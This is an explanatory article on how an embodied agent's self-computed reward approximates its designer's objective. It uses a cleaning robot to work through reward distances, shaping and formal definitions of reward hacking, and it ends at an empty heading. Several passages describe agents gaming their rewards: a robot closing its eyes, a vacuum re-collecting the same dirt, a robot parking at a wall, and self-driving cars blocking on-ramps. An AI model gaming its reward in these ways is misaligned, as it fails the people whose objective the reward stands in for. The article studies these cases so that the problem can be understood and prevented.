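# How an embodied agent's internal reward approximates an external objective

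## What it means for an agent to compute its own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot or, in models of behaviour, an animal) learns by trial and error to obtain more of a number called reward. When the task is a board game, the software that runs the game stores the position and the rules, so it can give the agent a correct score. A household robot has no such software, so to keep learning after it leaves the factory, it has to compute its reward from its camera, a few other sensors and its memory. This reward stands in for something the owner wants done in the house, but the robot cannot see most of the house at any one moment.

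Much of the field sets this difficulty aside. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that most modern systems let the learner experience reward directly, even when other parts of the world are hidden from it. In real tasks, the agent must often bring the world into a state that it can confirm only through imperfect perception. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. A household version would be a robot vacuum with a forward-facing camera and a dust sensor in its intake that counts particles as they pass. Its owner wants the dirt out of the house.

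### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, which for the cleaning robot includes where every crumb lies, where the furniture stands and how full the bag is. The robot receives an observation oₜ (an image, a particle count, the battery charge) rather than the state itself, and picks an action aₜ, such as driving forward. The world then moves to a new state, and a new observation arrives with a reward rₜ₊₁, which is a single number. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for picking actions from what it has observed. The agent can use only its history, hₜ = o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₜ, and a practical robot keeps only a summary of that.

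The agent tries to maximize the return, which adds up future rewards and usually gives later ones less weight:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot receives no reward for two steps of clean hallway, then 10 on the third step, in the kitchen, and nothing afterwards. The return from the start of the hallway is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on, so the start of the hallway has a value of 8.1 although its reward is zero.

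Nobody supplies the values; the agent has to learn them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated creatures a standard method for this, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(h,a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a after history h, and revises it at every step:

Q(hₜ,aₜ) ← (1 − α)Q(hₜ,aₜ) + α[rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(hₜ₊₁,a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Inside the square brackets, the formula takes the reward as given, while the second term is the agent's current prediction. Errors in the value estimate tend to shrink with experience, and provably do so in simple settings, but nothing in the formula corrects a wrong reward. For example, if the dust sensor counts carpet fluff as dirt, the agent will learn how much of this mistaken reward to expect from collecting fluff.

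Values can act as rewards, which is one reason people confuse the two. Animal psychologists call food a primary reinforcer. They call a sound that has regularly preceded food a secondary reinforcer, because the animal will learn to work for the sound. Singh and colleagues match reward to the primary kind, which evolution built in, and learned value to the secondary kind. Similar terms add to the confusion. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the "critic", which produces the primary reward, from the "adaptive critic", which is the part of the learner that predicts return.

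### Where the critic sits

The usual textbook picture consists of an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, the environment returns states, and a critic in the environment computes reward from those states. This is close to literally true for a chess program. For an animal, it would mean that something in the animal's surroundings judges its situation and supplies the reward. Singh and colleagues call the picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animal reward.

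Their second picture divides the environment in two. The external environment is everything outside the organism. It receives the organism's actions and returns sensations. The internal environment is inside the organism and includes the critic. It converts sensations into the states and rewards that the learner receives. The learner, the innermost box, issues decisions, which the internal environment (an animal's muscles, for instance) turns into actions. The organism is the internal environment and the learner together. As Barto insists, an "agent" in the technical sense is therefore only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. In the cleaning robot, the agent is the learning algorithm with its policy. The camera, the dust sensor, the motor controllers and the code that calculates reward belong to the internal environment.

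The critic is therefore inside the agent's body but outside the learner. Singh and colleagues credit Sutton and Barto with recognizing the problem with the older picture. Sutton and Barto hold that natural and artificial learners presumably compute reward within their own bodies, but that theory should still treat it as external to the agent, because anything the learner cannot change at will counts as environment, even if the learner knows exactly how it works. A cleaning robot, for example, might store a full description of its reward program and still be able to raise the output only by acting. This boundary is a convention in theory, but for a physical robot it is an assumption about the hardware, which is somewhat weakened if the robot can cover its own lens.

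Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as a piece of food, and "reward signal" for what the brain produces in response. A pat on the head, for example, is an external event that sets off a signal inside the agent. Here, "internal reward" always means the signal.

### The objective and its stand-in

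How well a reward tracks an external objective depends on which facts the critic can use. Calling the reward "internal" doesn't help us judge this if, as in the second picture, every reward signal arises inside the organism.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, supply the symbols. They write R_E for the reward function that expresses the designer's goals and R_I for the one the designer builds into the agent. The two may differ on purpose, since a learner with limited computing power can do better by the designer's goals when it pursues slightly different ones. Their formal set-up, however, takes the history of observations and actions as the state, so R_E and R_I both read the same record. That suits their question. It also removes the difficulty a household robot faces, because the owner cares about crumbs that never appeared in any image. The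 definitions therefore need different inputs:

- The external objective scores what happens in the world. Its score for one step is R_E(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and J_E(π) is the total a policy can expect to collect.
- The internal reward is rₜ₊₁ = R_I(hₜ₊₁), a number computed from the agent's own sensors and memory. J_I(π) is the return that a policy can expect from it.

Learning pushes J_I up, and the designer wants J_E to go up. R_E appears nowhere in the Q-learning formula.

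The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes much the same distinction. In the classical theory, the agent perceives its reward at every step, either through a dedicated channel or by calculating it from the history. The post defines a variant in which the agent can only estimate its reward by running an experiment, which may take substantial resources. R_E is often like this, as when someone has to move a sofa to learn whether there is dirt under it.

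For the cleaning robot, let D(s) be the grams of loose dirt in the house when the world is in state s. The objective for one step is the dirt removed during that step:

R_E = D(sₜ) − D(sₜ₊₁)

The undiscounted sum of this reward over a whole run is the dirt at the start minus the dirt at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel. A robot therefore gains nothing by spilling dirt and picking it up again. Dirt that the residents carry in lowers the total, but if the robot has no influence on that dirt, the total falls by the same amount for every policy and their ranking doesn't change.

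No sensor on the robot measures D. A designer might try two substitutes:

- The camera reward is minus the share of the image that the robot's software labels as dirt.
- The intake reward is the number of particles the dust sensor has counted since the last step.

Both rewards are sensible first attempts, but they diverge from the objective in different ways. The camera reward depends only on dirt in view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the extreme case, in which a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. The intake reward requires the robot to pick something up, but the sensor doesn't detect where the particles came from. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a vacuum that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. Ten passes over the same 5 grams would earn 50 grams' worth of intake reward. The objective would be 5 grams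 if the dirt stayed in the bag after the last pass, and zero if it leaked out again. These thought experiments show that R_I and R_E can diverge, but not how often a real vacuum would find such a trick.

### What the robot can measure for itself

The test of whether a reward is internal comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds robot controllers by scoring them and copying the best. In *Evolutionary Robots*, Floreano and Urzelai (2000) sort the components of such scores along what they call an external-internal dimension. A component is internal if the robot can measure it by itself, such as its energy level or the state of its sensors, and external if it cannot, such as the exact distance between the robot and an obstacle. The distinction is only formal in simulation, where the programmer can read every value, but on a real robot, measuring an external component requires extra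 equipment, such as an overhead camera with tracking software.

Their scores determine which controllers are copied into the next generation, and no robot learns from these scores during its life. The criterion still applies to reward because it concerns only where the information comes from.

An agent's reward can be more or less internal, for two reasons. First, a score can mix internal and external components. Floreano and Urzelai compare two ways of scoring a legged robot that should learn to walk. One adds a term for the rhythm of the leg controller, which the robot can read itself, to a term that multiplies the distance covered by the state of a bump sensor under the belly. Distance has to be measured from outside, so this score is partly external. The other score adds the current sent to the motors to the state of the bump sensor, and is entirely internal. It needs no extra equipment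 and transfers easily between robots, but they warn that it may well produce robots that dance on the spot. Second, a robot can measure some quantities better than others. A wheeled robot can estimate distance by counting wheel turns, though they judge this unreliable. The cleaning robot's particle count is about as internal as a quantity can be. The robot can also estimate, with some error, how dirty the room it stands in is, but it cannot estimate the dust behind the refrigerator.

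An agent's own measurements can track an objective better than an outside observer's, as one of Floreano and Urzelai's experiments suggests. They had evolved pairs of robots, a predator and a faster prey, and scored both by the time until contact, which the robots measured with onboard clocks. Other researchers had scored simulated chases by the distance between predator and prey, as an observer who could see the whole arena might. Floreano and Urzelai reran their experiment in simulation and scored the evolved robots both ways. Almost all the best prey did equally well on both measures. The predators all scored very low on distance but were good at catching their prey. Instead of chasing a faster robot, they waited by a wall or struck only when the prey moved in a particular direction at a particular position. If the objective is to catch prey, time until contact tracked it better than distance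 did. Floreano and Urzelai add that internal measures will not always be better.

An outside observer's score is therefore also a measurement, not J_E itself. An owner who inspects the kitchen every evening and gives the robot a mark out of five sees better than the robot and can open cupboards, but she may never look behind the refrigerator.

### Why internal does not mean curious

The term "internal reward" sounds much like "intrinsic motivation", which in psychology and robotics means the drive to do something for its own sake, as in play or curiosity. Researchers have built artificial versions of this drive by rewarding agents for encountering something novel or surprising. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that the computational literature sometimes treats "intrinsic" as a synonym of "internal". They use "internal" and "external" to describe where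 a reward originates, and "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe what kind of reward it is.

They explain this with the example of a child doing homework. If he works to avoid punishment by his parents, his motive is external and extrinsic. If he works because he believes it will lead to his dream job, his motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. If he works because mathematics is fun, his motive is internal and intrinsic. They formally define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, whatever those pieces mean. Surprise is intrinsic because it compares what the agent expected with what it got, while hunger is not, because it matters that the signal is about food. A later survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adopts the same definition.

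By this test, both of the cleaning robot's candidate rewards are internal and extrinsic, because they are about dirt. A bonus for camera images that the robot failed to predict would be internal and intrinsic, and would lead the robot to watch the television because its images are hard to predict.

Barto doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be separated so cleanly, and prefers to place them on a continuum. Objects in the outside world trigger curiosity, and the reward from food depends on how full the animal is, so both kinds of reward depend on both the internal and external environments. On either view, a reward can be internal without involving curiosity. Intrinsic reward also differs from learned value. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food or comfort. The urge to explore also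 persists without further pairing with such rewards, while a secondary reinforcer loses its effect unless it continues to be paired with the primary one.

### A thermostat, a hungry animal and a remote server

An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature from its own sensor, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off. The error it computes stands in for an external objective, a comfortable room, but is not an internal reward because the thermostat doesn't learn from it. Barto also distinguishes systems that seek an equilibrium and stop when the error reaches zero from reinforcement learners, which keep exploring for something better. This distinction matters less for the definition, because designers often reward an agent for reducing a bodily or mechanical deficit. A thermostat that experimented with heating times and learned from minus the measured temperature error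 would have an internal reward.

A hungry animal's external objective is reproductive success, which no animal can sense. Singh, Lewis and Barto represent it as a fitness function that assigns one number to an entire life, so here there may be a J_E with no step-by-step R_E behind it. The internal reward is the signal the brain produces when the animal eats. It depends on the state of the body as well as on the food, and it can diverge from the body's needs. Singh and colleagues cite findings that animals eagerly eat food of no apparent use to them, and that animals which lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

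The reward signal is also hard to infer from an animal's behavior. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When they were later tested well fed, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that food was now less rewarding. Hunger evidently affects the policy directly, as well as through reward.

The third case is a cleaning robot that sends its camera images to a remote server, which calculates the reward and sends it back. By the test of information, the reward is still internal, because the server's only view of the house comes from the robot's own camera. It would not count as internal if we defined internal reward by location, since the critic is now outside the body. The reward would stay internal even if the server ran a network trained on people's judgments of cleanliness, much as in reinforcement learning from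 human feedback (RLHF), as long as the robot's own sensors supplied all the network's input while the robot worked. If the server also received images from a camera on the kitchen ceiling, the reward would become partly external, even if the robot stored every score in its own memory.

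## What counts as a good approximation of the objective

A cleaning robot's reward doesn't have to equal the grams of dirt it removes. If the robot earned ten points per gram instead of one, it would learn the same behavior. The owner needs a reward that leads to a clean house once the robot has learned to collect as much of it as it can. There are three standards by which to judge this:

- Average error is the average size of the gap between R_I and R_E over some record of behavior, such as a month of the robot's own runs.
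- The ranking is correct if J_I(π₁) > J_I(π₂) exactly when J_E(π₁) > J_E(π₂), for every pair of policies.
- Regret is J_E(π_E) − J_E(π_I), where π_E is the best policy by the objective and π_I is the best policy by the internal reward.

Regret is what the owner actually loses, but to measure it directly she has to train a robot on the reward and score the result. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this takes a lot of resources, and that when the robot scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward was bad or the learning algorithm failed to optimize a good one. Measuring average error takes fewer resources, because the owner can weigh the dirt after some recorded runs and compare the weights with the rewards.

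The standards can disagree completely. Suppose the robot makes one decision each evening. It can clean the kitchen, which removes 100 grams of dirt, clean the hallway, which removes 60, or park facing a wall, which removes nothing. In its record, it chose the kitchen on 50% of evenings, the hallway on 49.9% and the wall on 0.1%. Here are three rewards it might compute:

| Internal reward | Kitchen (worth 100) | Hallway (worth 60) | Wall (worth 0) | Average error | Ranking | Regret |
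|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the objective | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 719 | Correct | 0 |
| Hallway and wall swapped | 100 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Wrong below the top | 0 |
| Wall overrated | 100 | 60 | 110 | 0.11 | Wrong at the top | 100 |

The reward that overrates the wall has by far the lowest average error of the three, but it is the only one that ruins the robot's behavior. Its error at the wall is 110 points, which averages out to only 0.11 because the robot has faced the wall just 0.1% of the time. Learning pushes the policy toward the highest reward available, which is 110 at the wall against 100 in the kitchen, so the robot parks at the wall every evening. A camera-based reward could easily have this flaw, since a blank wall has no dirt on it and the robot's software may score it as a spotless floor.

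The swapped reward has a problem that its regret of 0 doesn't reveal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. Similarly, if somebody shuts the kitchen door, the robot with the swapped reward will face the wall, and its regret will rise from 0 to 60.

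### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a second harmless change, potential-based shaping. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

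R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, nearly all of the shaping reward cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so it shifts the return of every policy equally. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which one is best.

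Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* work through a small case. A bicycle is three moves from a point where it can step to a goal worth 100, and it loses 1 on each of those moves. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 per round trip and does better to ride back and forth forever than to reach the goal. Klassen quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving toward its goal but not punished for driving away, rode in circles around its starting point. Giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes this. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4. The round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus, while the direct route to the goal earns 106 instead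 of 97.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not of this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This is useful for a robot that computes its own reward because Φ doesn't have to be accurate. The robot can estimate its progress from its own memory and reward itself for changes in the estimate. If the estimate is poor, it may learn slowly, but its best policy will be the same. In tasks that end, this holds only if the final potential is the same however the run went. The dirt reward D(sₜ) − D(sₜ₊₁) has the shaping form, with Φ = −D and γ = 1, but it can change which policy is best because different policies leave different amounts of dirt at the end, and the objective depends only on that amount.

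### Distances between rewards

A sensible measure of how far R_I is from R_E should ignore scaling and shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to do this in two steps. The first replaces each reward by a standard version:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The term for s′ removes the part of the shaping that depends on s′ in the same way. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which doesn't depend on the scale of either reward and is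 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. When the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, as in a task with a goal, the standard version differs from the original by a constant, so the correlation can be computed from the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a reward computed from images with the true one.

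The result depends heavily on the choice of coverage. For the reward that overrates the wall, the correlation over the robot's own record is 0.985 and the distance is 0.09. If the three plans count equally, the correlation falls to −0.30 and the distance rises to 0.81. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for example by using a policy that acts at random.

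Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC on two counts. It bounds regret relative to the size of the reward numbers, but the loss should be measured relative to everything the agent could have gained. It can also report a distance between rewards that rank all policies identically, because it doesn't account for a third harmless change. Suppose a pass over a rug picks up dirt half the time. A reward of 10 for a success and 0 for a failure is equivalent to a reward of 5 for every pass, since the expected reward for the action is the same. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. In a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution.

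Their own family of distances, STARC (standardised reward comparison), removes all three. One version replaces R by the expected value of R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy. It then divides the result by its size and measures the gap between the two rewards. They prove that for any STARC distance d there is a constant U such that, whenever the internal reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

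J_E(π₁) − J_E(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_E − min J_E) · d(R_E, R_I)

Worst-case regret also has a matching lower bound, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for keeping it low. To see why this is plausible, we can describe each policy by how often it makes each transition. Each policy is then a point in a space, and each reward is a direction in that space. The worst-case regret grows with the angle between the directions of the two rewards.

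In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the standard form of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are rougher in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. It still ranked as closer to the true reward than the negated reward, which had an estimate of 1.7.

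These distances all need R_E as an input, which a robot's owner doesn't have in usable form. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the rewards in the cluster depend on the same camera, because they could all be wrong about the wall in the same way.

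### When small error does guarantee low regret

The wall example also shows what is missing from a small average error. We can split regret into three parts:

regret = [J_E(π_E) − J_I(π_E)] + [J_I(π_E) − J_I(π_I)] + [J_I(π_I) − J_E(π_I)]

The first part is the error on the policy the owner would want, and it is 0 for the kitchen. The middle part is 100 − 110 = −10 here, and it can never be positive because π_I is the best policy by the internal reward. The last part is the error on the policy the robot learns, and it is 110. The total is 100. We can learn little about the last part from the average error over the record, because the record contains so few evenings at the wall.

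A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far behavior can move from the record. Suppose the average error on the record is ε, and neither π_E nor π_I does anything more than K times as often as the record does. For a single decision, the average error under each policy is then at most Kε, and regret is at most 2Kε. The wall policy faces the wall 1,000 times as often as the record does, so K is 1,000 and the bound is 220, which is useless. If the designer let the robot choose each plan at most twice as often as before, K would be 2. The robot could still clean the kitchen on 99.8% of evenings and would face the wall on the other 0.2%. It would lose 0.2 grams against the best policy allowed.

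Gleave and colleagues prove a version for many steps. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. If K times the coverage distribution is at least as large as the probability of every transition, at every time, under both optimal policies, then

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R_E‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_E‖₂ measures the overall size of the objective's values. Regret does vanish as the distance goes to zero, but K can be very large. With uniform coverage K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or four million for a toy house with 1,000 states and four actions. The formula is more useful for showing what has to be small than for certifying any particular robot.

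More recent results still depend on coverage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of models trained on an imperfect reward in terms of the reward's error on the sampled data and a coverage factor. That factor can be infinite if the trained model concentrates where the data are sparse. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for problems with a given level of coverage, some regret from approximation error and some from limited data are unavoidable in the worst case.

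Coverage can also fail because the world has changed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a navigation reward on top of a terrain classifier that she trained on grass and dirt. When the robot meets lava, the classifier produces a meaningless label, so the reward for driving into the lava is arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the places she had in mind. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior on her test courses, so the robot should consider both possible and plan cautiously. Similarly, a month of accurate scores on tile floors would be little evidence that the cleaning robot's reward is accurate on the new carpet.

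### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking loosely means scoring high on the reward while failing the objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_I(π) < J_I(π′) and J_E(π) > J_E(π′)

That is, some switch between policies raises the internal reward and lowers the objective, whether or not any learning algorithm would make that switch.

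Their example is also a household robot, which can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two sets of rooms produce a conflict. But conflicts are possible if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans the attic one evening in ten and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 on average, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing, although the owner much prefers the second policy.

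Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. Unhackable means that switching policies never raises the return on one reward while lowering it on the other. The argument is easiest to see for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result. If the two rewards never conflict, some policy is best by both and another is worst by both. By using the coin to choose between these two, the robot can match the return of any third policy on either reward. Suppose a 60% chance of choosing the best policy matches the third policy on the objective, but a 40% chance matches it on the internal reward. A 50% chance then does worse than the third policy on the objective and better on the internal reward, so the rewards conflict. The two percentages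 must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the rankings the same. The result still holds when only policies with close to the maximum reward are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable reward with a different ranking always exists.

By this definition, a reward that merely correlates with the objective is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition includes policies that score low on the reward and high on the objective, which training would be unlikely to find.

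Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead choose a base policy, such as typical human driving or the robot's behavior before training, and require R_I and R_E to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions it visits. This requirement excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a stand-in, such as the objective with its sign reversed. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for R_I does worse on the objective than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one.

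In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The reward is average speed, which correlates with the objective of short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. The policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. In this and the four other environments tested, the reward correlated with the objective under the base policy, but optimizing the reward without restraint led to worse performance on the objective than the base policy achieved.

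The two definitions give different results for the robot's evening plans. With the record as the base policy, the robot removes about 80 grams an evening. The reward that swaps the hallway and the wall has a correlation of 0.991 with the objective, and the reward that overrates the wall has a correlation of 0.985. Both rewards are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, only the reward that overrates the wall leads to hacking, because it lowers the amount removed from 80 grams to none, while the swapped reward raises it to 100. The two correlations are nearly the same, so they don't predict this difference.

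What a correlation does provide is a guarantee close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any policy π that does only things the base policy π₀ sometimes does,

[J_E(π) − J_E(π₀)]/σ_E ≥ (1/r) · {[J_I(π) − J_I(π₀)]/σ_I − √((1 − r²)χ²)}

Here J is the average reward per step, and σ_E and σ_I are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much π differs from π₀ in how often it does each thing. In the example of the overrated wall, a policy that always cleans the kitchen does so twice as often as in the record, which gives a χ² of 1. The theorem then guarantees a gain of at least 17 grams, and the actual gain is 20. Always facing the wall gives a χ² of 999, for which the theorem allows a loss of up to 81 grams, and the actual loss is 80. If the designer subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward, as the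 formula suggests, cleaning the kitchen scores higher than facing the wall. The theorem guarantees that the objective has improved whenever the right-hand side is positive, but it doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar baseline for very capable agents. The baseline is the best policy that contains no information about the environment or the objective. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that fully optimizes a fixed reward over outcomes does much worse than this baseline, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the objective. The main condition is that optimizing an arbitrary reward in a complex world nearly always ends far worse than doing nothing useful.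 The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

### When the designer observes more than the agent

The definitions and distances above treat R_I and R_E as functions of the same states. But a household robot and its owner observe the house differently. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider this case while asking which goals can be expressed as a reward. They call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if it belongs to a designer with separate observations, which may contain more information than the agent's.

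Their main theorem concerns preferences among possible histories and gambles over them. A reward and a discount that depend only on the latest experience can reproduce such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice. Under the fifth, placing the same experience before two futures may shrink the preference between them by a factor that depends on that experience, but may not change it in any other way. The theorem also holds for objective goals, where the reward is defined on what the designer observes and the designer sends it to the agent as a signal. The robot alone in the house receives no such signal, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists but not that the robot can compute it.

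A reward based on the robot's observations must be the same for any two events that produce the same history. Suppose a robot with only a camera cleans a rug that holds 10 grams of dirt, and the rug looks clean afterwards. In 80% of passes the dirt went into the bag, and in the other 20% the brush swept it under the refrigerator. A reward of 8 per pass differs from the grams bagged by either 2 or 8, with an average error of 3.2. But its expected total equals the objective's for every policy, so its regret is zero. In general, the robot can match the objective's ranking of policies if it rewards itself with the expected value of R_E given its whole history, including its own actions.

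This works only if the probabilities are right for whatever the robot learns to do. If driving faster leaves the rug looking just as clean but puts the dirt in the bag only 30% of the time, a reward based on the final image still gives 8 for a pass that is now worth 3. The robot can make more passes in an hour at that speed, so it will learn to drive fast. A reward that took speed into account would give 3 for the same pass.

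Memory also limits how well a reward can approximate the objective. Bowling and colleagues point out that if preferences satisfy only the four standard axioms, one can still define the reward for each new experience as the change in the value of the whole history. But computing that reward may require a complete record of the history, which a bounded agent cannot keep. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state. For example, if a cleaning robot's state is only its latest image, no reward on that state can express its owner's goal of having each room cleaned exactly once a day. The goal becomes expressible if the robot also stores a list of the rooms it has cleaned since morning.

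## What onboard sensors can and cannot reveal about the objective

A robot's sensors are most reliable when they measure the robot itself. The cleaning robot has a gauge for its battery but none for the dust in the hallway. If its owner wanted it only to stay charged, the robot could compute a nearly perfect reward. Animals have a similar task when they keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within safe limits, a process biologists call homeostasis.

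### When the objective is the state of the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a reward for this task. They describe the body at time t by a list of variables Hₜ, such as glucose level and temperature, and give each variable hᵢ a set point hᵢ*, its ideal value. The distance from the set points is the drive:

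drive(Hₜ) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

rₜ₊₁ = drive(Hₜ) − drive(Hₜ₊₁)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, for example, the drive is the square of the deviation, so a robot whose battery is 20 points below full has a drive of 400. Its first 10 points of charge lower the drive to 100 and earn a reward of 300, while the next 10 points earn 100.

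Their main result is that an agent which maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. We can see why by writing out the return and collecting the terms for each moment:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = drive(H₀) − (1 − γ)[drive(H₁) + γ·drive(H₂) + γ²·drive(H₃) + …]

No policy can change the starting drive, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. If γ is 1, everything cancels except the first and last drives, and an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that stayed well fed. The dirt reward D(sₜ) − D(sₜ₊₁) has the same form, so the robot does better to clean in the morning than in the evening only if later rewards are discounted.

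The return also covers future deviations, so the agent can learn to act before a deviation occurs. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. When the researchers then presented the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned the same anticipatory response.

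An agent needs a sensor that responds to the right thing. Food takes time to digest, so an animal rewarded only when its blood sugar rose would get that reward long after the meal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food or water from its taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters disabled that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and through a tube to the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty. The second group did not switch to it, although it delivered the same amount of water.

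Such an estimate can also be too high, as when animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Reward and bodily stability are equivalent only if the estimate is unbiased. Other researchers have since combined the theory with neural networks, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, and applied it to the brain's response to salt, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*.

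### When different states look alike

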